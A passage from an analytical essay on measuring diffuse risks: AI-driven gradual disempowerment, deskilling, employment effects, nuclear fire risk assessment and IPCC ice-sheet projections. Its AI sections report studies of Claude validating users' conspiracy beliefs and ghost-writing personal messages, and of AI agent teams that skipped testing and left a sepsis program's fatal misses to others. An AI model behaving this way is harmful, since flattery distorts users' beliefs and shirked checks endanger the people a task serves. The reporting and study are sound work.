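6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people earn money by working and help influence what companies produce by spending it. If AI does their work and nothing replaces their wages, they lose much of that influence.

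Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand more work and decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to spend years learning it, which makes human workers even less competitive.

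The milder outcome is harder to notice. People might stay wealthy through investments or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, could rise throughout, so a government that judged the transition by GDP would consider it a success and overlook people's loss of influence.

### Would people notice and stop it?

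One objection is that voters would demand a share of the profits long before they lost the power to get one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic pressures would also act on politicians and the media. This is plausible, but they don't estimate whether the pressure would grow faster than the political response. States that live on oil money are a rough comparison, because they also need little of their citizens' labor. Several of them give their citizens little say, which fits the argument. Norway has a lot of oil but is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that the pressure is real but that strong institutions can resist it, at least when most people still have jobs.

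Other critics doubt that AI will replace people so completely or so quickly. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI adoption lags decades behind invention. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that even human-level AI would produce a bureaucracy without humans. If organizations keep needing people, the third step fails. Slow adoption alone is a weaker objection, because it gives society more time to respond but doesn't alter the direction of change.

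*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political unrest could cut off the investment and electricity that AI needs. The result might be an early crisis that everybody notices, which would be harmful but different from a quiet, permanent loss.

The argument is also hard to test, because a growing economy fits both the milder version of the scenario and the view that nothing is wrong. Some measurements could still count against it. For example, the third step would look doubtful if AI came to do most office tasks and workers still received about 60% of national income. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how much influence people have lost.

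### Signs of lost judgment in Claude conversations

Two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* joined two from Anthropic to look for a related harm in individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

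To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. The last column of the table applies the rates to the researchers' example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

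| Sign in the conversation | Share | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 | over 300,000 |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| User seems to have acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with people who believed that family members or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote the full text of romantic messages, and some users who sent them said afterward that "it wasn't me".

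Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are too low, because a user who regrets a message may never go back and tell Claude. But errors by the AI rater could also make the figures too high. If it wrongly flagged only one conversation in 2,000, false alarms could account for all the apparent false beliefs. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater that marked everything "mild" would also be within one level unless the human chose "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

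Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics can't fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to reveal their problems.

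Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-up than average. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also more satisfied than average, but those who seemed to have acted against their values were much less satisfied. Someone who doesn't know they have been misled has no reason to complain, so a company that relies on ratings will miss this harm. OpenAI had the same problem with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

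The study is still far from measuring gradual disempowerment. It treats each conversation separately, so if someone asks for help with one small decision a day for a year, every conversation may rate "none" or "mild". It also deliberately excludes most loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost any power over their life, which is reasonable as long as the GPS works.

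### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish centers introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The margin of error for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors who use AI.

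After the AI arrived, the centers randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reports. Doctors therefore couldn't have distorted the comparison by saving the AI for difficult patients. But random assignment doesn't rule out other changes between the periods before and after the AI arrived, such as a different mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

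The fall was larger in centers that started with higher detection rates. The Polish researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. It could also be partly chance, because a center with an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three anyway.

A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, but did not confirm in a laboratory whether the growth was an adenoma.

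| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For both groups, the difference between the first and last columns could easily be due to chance. But a moderate loss of skill is also possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a lasting fall of about five points. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and the group was also gaining experience during the trial, which could hide a loss.

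Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might pay less attention while they are used to having AI and recover after they stop using it. A study by Okumura and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because unaided detection did not decline over three years in which doctors also had AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that result reassuring, although three years of ordinary practice could have offset some loss of skill. There is suggestive evidence of a temporary loss and only weak evidence of a permanent one.

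Even a real loss of skill wouldn't settle whether hospitals should use AI. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight points when it is on, about what the less experienced Norwegian doctors gained, and lowers it by six when it is off, as in Poland. Overall detection would fall only if doctors used AI for fewer than 43% of patients. A hospital that used it for 90% would gain 6.6 points on average, but its doctors would do worse than before whenever the system broke down.

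### Safe agents in less safe teams

Actions that are harmless on their own can also add up to harm within a single AI system. Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as one agent running the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had it. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for at least 95% of cases caught and an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient, and the budget pays for only 14 treatments, so the agents had to choose how to balance lives against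 money.

The researchers gave the sepsis task either to one agent or to a manager and eight programmers, and ran each setup about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or about 17 more missed patients out of 28. For two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So no one could have predicted the sepsis result by testing only the single agent or by testing the team on another task.

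Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they more often treated fixing it as somebody else's job. Once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation fit the news task less well, holding consistently for only one model.

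Having programmers review each other's work or share a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. The researchers introduced this change themselves, so its effect is stronger evidence for their explanation than the statistical adjustment is.

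All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' agents may behave differently. The word "safe" is also open to dispute. A team that saved money was following one of its two instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between the two as the right one. Few people would defend missing 17 more dying patients to save money, but in closer cases the choice of standard matters.

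This kind of harm is the easiest of the group to include in a safety framework, because one company usually controls the whole team of agents and can run the same test on one agent and on nine.

### Employment has a public record

Reduced employment is another harm with no single cause, but researchers can measure it without help from AI companies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. They found no evidence that AI has displaced workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

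The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that AI took the jobs of one in five young workers. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put employment in exposed jobs at about 89.

The cause is still in dispute. When the first version appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that employment of older workers held steady or grew in two of the exposed occupations, and that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. Interest rates alone don't easily explain why only young workers were affected, though employers who want to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Researchers are still much better placed to study this question than gradual disempowerment, for which they don't yet agree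 on what to count.

The difference is mostly in which records exist. Brookings describes how researchers combine estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI with payroll data. ADP collects those data to pay people and did so before ChatGPT existed, which gives researchers a baseline. The Norwegian doctors' trial relied on a similar resource, a national registry of colonoscopies. Nobody kept a comparable record of how well people made decisions or wrote difficult letters before they had chatbots, and it is now too late to start one.

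### Who should do the measuring?

When a harm comes from many people using many developers' models, any one developer can fairly say that it didn't cause the harm. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes, and concludes that much of the work of managing it falls downstream, on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. This is sensible, but a particular body has to run the surveys that would measure the harm. If no body has that job, risk assessments will leave the harm out for the same reason that the sepsis program went untested.

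Developers should still do some of the measurement, because only they have users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations, so OpenAI or Google could produce comparable figures. But a developer can't tell from its own records whether a doctor has lost skill or a graduate never got hired.

Hospitals and employers can observe such losses, but most are too small to measure them. By the standard formula, it takes about 1,250 examinations before and 1,250 after to have an 80% chance of noticing that a detection rate has fallen from 30% to 25%. No doctor in the Norwegian trial did more than 325 in one phase. National registries and statistical agencies are the best candidates to be responsible for tracking the totals because they can pool results from many workplaces. They would need usage data from developers, and workplaces would have to keep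 doing a random sample of tasks without AI. If AI helps, some patients would miss that benefit because of this sampling.

Public bodies would also have to act on what they found. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for acting through institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organization, STABL. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast models improve. They see making individual models safe as only one defense among many, and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, as the most neglected. They want to reform institutions and criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

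Kapoor and colleagues agree with Kulveit and colleagues that safe individual models won't be enough, but they disagree about how far people can rely on institutions. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they need them, so reform gets harder as that need shrinks. If adoption is slow, there is time to reform institutions while workers and voters still have leverage. The employment figures so far fit slow change better than rapid displacement, but the gap for young workers has kept widening since 2025.

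Resilience also depends on some of the skills that AI may erode. A hospital can withstand the failure of its AI only if its doctors can still work without it, and it is unclear from the Polish and Norwegian results how well they could. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific harms and benefits of AI, including its effects on the labor market. This is possible where data collection began before AI arrived, as it did with the registries and payroll records.

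## Reactor fires enter nuclear safety calculations

US nuclear regulators first put fire into a safety calculation after one bad accident, without a long record of serious reactor fires. In 1974, the draft of a government study of reactor accidents left fire out of its calculations. On March 22, 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems at once. The final version of the study, published seven months later, included an estimate for fire.

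### Event trees and fault trees

The study used probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how often a complex system will have accidents and how bad they will be. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for past cases to show how often they happen, so engineers break each possible accident into smaller failures that are common enough to have statistics.

They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the part failures and human errors that could cause it. Engineers need fault trees because they usually have failure records for pumps and valves but not for whole systems. According to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report*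 (1975), a typical fault tree in the study had several thousand components.

A hypothetical reactor has two backup cooling systems, either of which can protect the core. Each system fails if its pump fails (0.4% of the time), its valve sticks (0.5%) or its power cable is dead (0.1%), so the fault tree puts each system's chance of failure at about 1%. The reactor has to rely on its backup cooling if a pipe breaks or if a fire starts in the room that holds the cables. Each of these events happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

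| Accident | Calculation | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, both systems fail independently | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Fire has a 1-in-10 chance of burning both systems' cables | 1/1,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cables in separate rooms: fire burns one set, the other system fails by chance | 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 | 1 in a million |

The fire is a thousand times as dangerous as the broken pipe, although it is no more frequent and each system is as reliable as before. An analyst who treated the two systems as independent would have given the fire the same estimate as the pipe, 1 in 10 million.

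Engineers call this a common cause or common mode failure. Event trees can represent it, and the study's analysts did allow for cases in which one system's failure made another useless, but they had to know about the connection first. Two systems with no shared pump, valve or power supply look separate on a wiring diagram even if their cables run through the same room.

### What the draft study left out

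The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scale use of the method, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen directed it for the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The August 1974 draft estimated 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years.

The commission's own regulatory staff noticed the gap less than four months before the Browns Ferry fire. In comments sent to Rasmussen on December 2, 1974, they warned that a fire in a cable room might cause significant common mode failures and wrote, "It is not apparent that this has been considered" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). The staff also listed fire among the events that the draft mentioned but left out of its calculations without a consistent justification.

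But the reviewers thought that only two of the omissions they had found could change the study's results, and fire wasn't one of them. The two were severe earthquakes and a type of control rod accident. The reviewers also believed the draft's estimate of core melts was substantially too high.

The study team later said it had considered large electrical fires qualitatively, but the draft did not quantify them. *A Short History of Fire Safety Research*, by Woods, Salley and Nowlen, reports that regulators had judged fire protection by local fire codes and insurers' ratings, which are meant to save lives and property. Few plant designers recognized that a fire could threaten the reactor itself. Like the war planners who ignored fire, regulators and designers had inherited a definition of the problem that left out this danger.

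### A candle at Browns Ferry

Workers at Browns Ferry were sealing the holes where cables passed through a wall. To find leaks, one of them held a candle to a seal and watched which way the smoke went. A draft sucked the flame into a crack, and the polyurethane foam caught fire. Workers had started fires this way several times before and beaten them out with a flashlight.

This fire spread to the cables on both sides of the wall and burned for almost eight hours, largely because the operators were afraid that water would short out vital equipment. Once they used water, they soon had the fire under control. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out all of the emergency core cooling systems of Unit 1 and many of those of Unit 2. In the control room, instruments gave false readings, and systems appeared to start and stop by themselves.

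According to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the worst moment came after five and a half hours. The operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only pump still adding water to the reactor was meant for another purpose and was too small for the long term. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

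The plant also broke the rules on keeping cables apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* quotes federal inspectors who had complained about the cable installations a year before the fire. Inspectors had therefore recorded part of the danger, but not in a form that a fault tree built from design drawings would include.

### The first estimate and its critics

The final version of WASH-1400 came out in October 1975 with a supplement on the Browns Ferry fire. WASH-1400 calculated that a similar fire had a 1-in-300 chance of leading to a core melt. Woods and colleagues report that, by this calculation, such fires added about 20% to the frequency of core damage from all other causes. The study's overall estimate, which also reflected corrections of some errors, was by then 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400 concluded that fire had no significant effect on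 its results.

An increase of 20% is small for an estimate this uncertain, so the conclusion follows if the 1 in 300 figure is about right. Fires would have tripled the total if the true chance was 1 in 30, and added 2% if it was 1 in 3,000.

The NRC asked a group of outside experts and officials, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. The group found the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the estimate of core melts was too high or too low, and were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. They were "unconvinced" that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study concluded.

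Lewis and colleagues' best example comes from the fire calculation. Four of the relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the study estimated the chance that they would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed more water. It assumed that the valves failed at random, after five and a half hours on average, and got 63%. That model gives 63% for any average, because the chance of failing before the average time is always 1 − 1/e, so the figure contained no information about the valves. The valves ran on compressed air and stopped because their shared tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

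The reviewers declined to offer a better figure than 1 in 300, and the errors could have made that figure too high or too low. The staff had saved the reactor by improvising, and the reviewers thought the main study gave too little credit for improvisation.

The study left earthquakes out on the basis of estimates that showed they might matter. According to the regulatory staff's comments, the draft put the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the chance that such an earthquake would melt the core at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The top of both ranges gives 1 core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, a sixth of the draft's total. The staff thought a better calculation would make damaging shaking about five times as likely, which would bring the risk from earthquakes close to that from everything else combined.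 They also thought a well-designed plant would survive more often than the study assumed, so the true figure could have been much lower.

The Lewis review nearly destroyed the study's reputation. In January 1979 the NRC responded with a policy statement, published with instructions to its staff (NRC 1979), and disavowed the study's executive summary. NRC historians write that a major reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, then rescued the work.

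### The rules came before the numbers

The NRC acted on fire before it had a reliable estimate of the risk. In November 1980 it issued Appendix R, a set of fire protection rules, and applied three sections to plants already running. One option for protecting backup systems in the same area was to keep them 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them, and to install automatic detectors and sprinklers. Plants also needed a shutdown station outside the main control room.

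The 20-foot distance was partly a guess, and the NRC paid for tests to check it. In a small room, hot gas collecting under the ceiling could damage cables 20 feet from the fire. Sprinklers that worked as designed would have prevented the damage, so the rule was adequate only when it combined the distance with sprinklers.

With NRC funding, George Apostolakis and his team at the University of California, Los Angeles, began developing a way to calculate fire risk in 1977. A computer model estimates how long a fire takes to damage the cables, and records of past fires give the chance that someone puts it out first. If cables fail after 15 minutes and crews extinguish 80% of such fires by then, the other 20% cause damage. Analysts then use that probability in the event tree instead of assuming that the systems fail independently.

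Plant owners used the method in studies of the Zion plant in 1981 and Indian Point in 1982, which found that fire could be an important part of the total risk. The NRC then included fire in its own studies of three more plants, and in June 1991 it asked all plant owners to look for ways their plants were vulnerable to fires, earthquakes and other external events.

Woods and colleagues summarize the 70 submissions, drawing on NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*. Only two owners reported significant vulnerabilities to fire, both in turbine buildings, but more than 60% made or identified improvements, about 240 in all. Most were changes to procedures and training, though some owners moved critical cables or upgraded fire barriers. Equipment location generally affected fire risk more than safety system design did.

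### Fire's share of the risk

Most plants' estimates of how often fire would damage the core fell between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years, according to an NRC (1999) staff paper. The 1975 estimate works out to about once in 100,000, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Plants had better fire protection by the 1990s, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the 1975 calculation came much closer to the later estimates than leaving fire out would have, even though it used a meaningless 63%.

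Fire often made up far more than 20% of the total risk. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found that about a third of plants reported more risk from fire than from internal failures such as broken pipes and stuck valves. Power Magazine's *Fire Safety Again Tops Nuclear Agenda* reported an NRC calculation that fire makes up half of all reactor safety risk.

Fire can account for a large share of the risk without having become more dangerous. When owners fix their pumps and valves, they reduce the risk from internal failures, and fire's share rises even if its frequency stays the same.

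### Were the estimates too high?

Many engineers in the industry think fire assessments are less realistic than assessments of internal failures. They complain that analysts repeatedly chose pessimistic values when they didn't know the real ones, for example for how often fires start, how fiercely electrical cabinets burn and how badly operators cope. Multiplying several cautious guesses together can produce a risk estimate that is far too high.

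There is some evidence for this. The NRC staff never validated the owners' figures and warned that the figures might rest on simplified assumptions. One of the two owners who had reported a vulnerability later found that the analysis had wrongly left out some equipment and operator actions. Once these were counted, the analysis no longer showed a vulnerability, but the owner improved the plant anyway.

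Other evidence suggests that the estimates were too low. In the late 1980s, NRC researchers looked at six issues that earlier fire studies had neglected. They had little data and could make only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they concluded that two of the issues, faults in control systems and ineffective firefighting, could each raise the calculated frequency of core damage tenfold at many plants. NRC's *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001) compared the methods with 25 real fires. It supported the general approach but found that the methods missed some events in those fires, such as several fires starting at once.

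The safety record can't settle the argument. If 100 reactors each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of core damage from fire, there would be one such accident per century on average, and a 74% chance of none in 30 years.

The NRC and EPRI tried to settle the question with better data. In September 2005 they published a joint method that drew on cable fire tests and on an expert panel's estimates of how often a burning cable switches equipment on by mistake, as had happened at Browns Ferry. Two plants began trials of the method but didn't complete them as planned, so it still hadn't been fully tested at the end of 2008.

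How much a biased estimate matters depends on its use. Rough figures were enough to direct owners' attention to turbine buildings and badly placed cables. Comparing fire with other risks requires more accuracy. Suppose a plant's true risk is 3 in 100,000 from internal failures and 2 in 100,000 from fire, but analysts triple the fire figure to be safe. Fire then looks twice as dangerous as internal failures, and the owner may spend money on fire barriers that would have done more good if spent on pumps. Lewis and colleagues had recommended that analysts without adequate data state the limits of their knowledge and give bounds, without pressure to quantify further. If the analysts had given a range of 1 to 6 in 100,000 for fire, this owner would have known that the ranking was uncertain.

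In July 2004, the NRC allowed reactor owners to replace the older fire rules with a standard that relies partly on risk calculations. Tests had shown that a barrier material meant to protect cables for an hour lasted only 15 to 43 minutes. Some owners replaced it, but those who adopt the new standard may be able to keep it if they can show that the plant is safe enough. Woods and colleagues see this as an advantage because it avoids unnecessary expense. But if the estimate of fire risk is too low, a barrier that failed its test could stay in place.

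## Ice-sheet collapse enters sea-level projections

Climate assessors began to account for a neglected danger, the rapid loss of polar ice, without an accident to prompt them, whereas nuclear regulators first calculated the risk from fire after one. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that summarizes climate research for governments, published a range for future sea level that excluded rapid changes in ice flow. Critics, including some IPCC authors, objected that readers would mistake it for the full range. In 2021 the IPCC drew a separate curve for the extreme case on the same graph as its main projections.

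### How an ice sheet can lose ice quickly

An ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it when its surface melts and when its glaciers carry ice into the sea. Many Antarctic glaciers end in floating ice shelves, which catch on islands and underwater rocks and so hold back the ice behind them. A shelf that breaks up hardly raises sea level, because it was already floating, but the glaciers behind it can then speed up.

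In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated within about five weeks. *Antarctica and the IPCC* notes that no existing model could simulate such a breakup or the glacier acceleration that followed.

The greatest worry is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 meters and mostly rests on rock below sea level. Where the rock slopes down inland, a retreating glacier ends in deeper and deeper water. The ice there is thicker and flows out faster, which causes more retreat. Some researchers also think that losing a floating ice shelf could expose an ice cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff would collapse and expose another behind it. Even the fastest collapse of the whole ice sheet would take centuries, so a sea-level projection for 2100 needs an estimate of how much of the ice sheet will be gone by then.

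### What the 2007 range contained

The glaciologist John Mercer warned of a West Antarctic disaster in 1978. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the IPCC's first three reports still left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables because the IPCC authors thought it improbable this century. By the fourth report, events like the Larsen B breakup had undermined that judgment, but the table still omitted rapid ice loss because the IPCC authors had no model for it.

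The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The table in its summary for policymakers labels this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, broke down the central estimate of sea-level rise for the highest emissions, which was 40 centimeters. Warming water expands and adds 28 centimeters, and mountain glaciers add 12. The two great ice sheets add nothing on balance, because snowfall outweighs surface melting and lowers sea level by 3 centimeters, while faster ice flow raises it by 3.

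The 3 centimeters for ice flow came from assuming that the extra loss observed from 1993 to 2003 would continue at the same rate. The IPCC also tried two other assumptions. If the extra loss faded away, the total would fall by 2 centimeters, and if it grew with temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimeters. The IPCC wrote that it couldn't assess the likelihood of any of the three, yet it included the constant rate in its total. Assuming a constant rate was also a forecast, and it wasn't obviously better than the other two.

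A member of the German delegation that helped approve the summary wrote the RealClimate post. The delegation proposed taking the ice-flow estimate out of the table and discussing it only in the text, so that readers could see what the range covered. The proposal found no support, partly because the IPCC's authors said they couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly.

The summary also said that understanding was too limited to give an upper bound for sea-level rise. But a chapter of the same report stated with confidence that extra discharge from West Antarctica would raise sea level by no more than about 10 millimeters a year. If the discharge climbed steadily to that rate over a century, it would add about half a meter, nearly doubling the top of the published range. Even from this crude calculation, a coastal planner could have seen that the omitted discharge could matter as much as everything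 in the table.

### How people read it

Many news articles reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 centimeters to 59, but the two figures weren't comparable. The 88-centimeter figure, from the 2001 report, was for 2100, used a wider confidence interval and included some uncertainty about ice flow in Greenland. On a comparable basis, the new central estimates were slightly higher than the old ones.

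Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC author, complained to Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that reporters and officials were taking the range as the full story. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers anchor on published numbers, and that the IPCC's drive for consensus hid the extremes. They also pointed out, in excerpts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting specialists' estimates, for the long-term risk. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) similarly complained that scientists who seemed deeply concerned about the ice sheets in private conversations were reluctant to say so publicly.

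*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter by some of the report's authors, called such criticism misleading. According to Skeptical Science, they argued that the report had openly said there was no consensus on the size of the effect. The report did say this, and some readers noticed. *Future Sea Level Changes*, a US government web page, gave the range of 18 to 59 centimeters, then explained that faster ice flow could raise the upper end to 79. A British assessment in 2009 included its own high-end scenario. Still, readers who copied the report's table left out the faster ice flow, and including it took extra work.

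### Why the authors gave no estimate

For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the assessment and analyzed IPCC documents. The 2007 IPCC authors agreed that new data were the main reason the old consensus broke down, but the paper also attributes the breakdown to how the IPCC selected its writing teams, organized the chapters and had people work together, which made the uncertainty harder to handle.

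The best evidence for this is that other teams in the same assessment acted differently. According to the excerpts in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), the team working on climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given increase in carbon dioxide) published the full spread of conflicting estimates. In the volume on impacts, the IPCC also gave a figure for ice. It had medium confidence that 1 to 4°C of warming would melt enough of Greenland, and possibly West Antarctica, to raise the sea by 4 to 6 meters or more over centuries to millennia. That isn't a projection for 2100, but it shows that the IPCC had ways to publish a very uncertain number.

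Oppenheimer helped write both the 2007 criticism and this study, so the study isn't neutral, though it is fairly generous to the authors it examines. None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and the study accepts that the authors may have been right not to force one. *Assessing Assessments* (O'Reilly 2009) reports that many people involved thought leaving the ice sheets out was brave, while others called it a serious error. I think both descriptions fit. It was reasonable to refuse to invent a best estimate, but there were alternatives to publishing a total without the missing part.

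### A caveat that few planners used

The 2013 report again gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise and used a caveat to describe the danger that the range left out. According to the caveat, only the collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise well above the range. The report gave medium confidence to the judgment that this would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" by 2100. It repeated the caveat in the chapter, the chapter's table and the summary's table.

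Kopp and colleagues examined how five regional assessments handled these words. All five had used the 2013 numbers without help from an IPCC author. Four tried to account for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason. The IPCC used "likely" to mean a chance of about two in three, but none of the five read it that way. Four took it to mean 90%, which made a rise above the range look much less probable than the IPCC believed. Five assessments are a small sample, but this is direct evidence that people who reuse a number can miss the warning beside it.

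A 2019 special report on the oceans raised the Antarctic estimate and extended its main graph to 2300. It also advised planners for the first time on which figures to use. They could use the likely range for projects that are easy to adapt, but for critical infrastructure they should also consider higher values, including ones from expert elicitation.

The table gives each report's main range for its highest emissions scenario. The start dates and scenarios differ, and the 2007 range stops in the 2090s, so ice accounts for only part of the change.

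| Report | Main range for about 2100 | What the range means | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Middle 90% of model results, likelihood not assessed | Excluded, with 0.1–0.2 m or more discussed in the text |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | About a two-in-three chance | Antarctic collapse excluded, with several tenths of a meter in a caveat |
| 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m | 17th to 83rd percentile | Higher Antarctic estimate included, more extreme results shown separately |
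| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | At least a two-in-three chance, for the processes included | Less certain processes excluded, but a separate curve shows almost 2 m |

### Asking experts in a structured way

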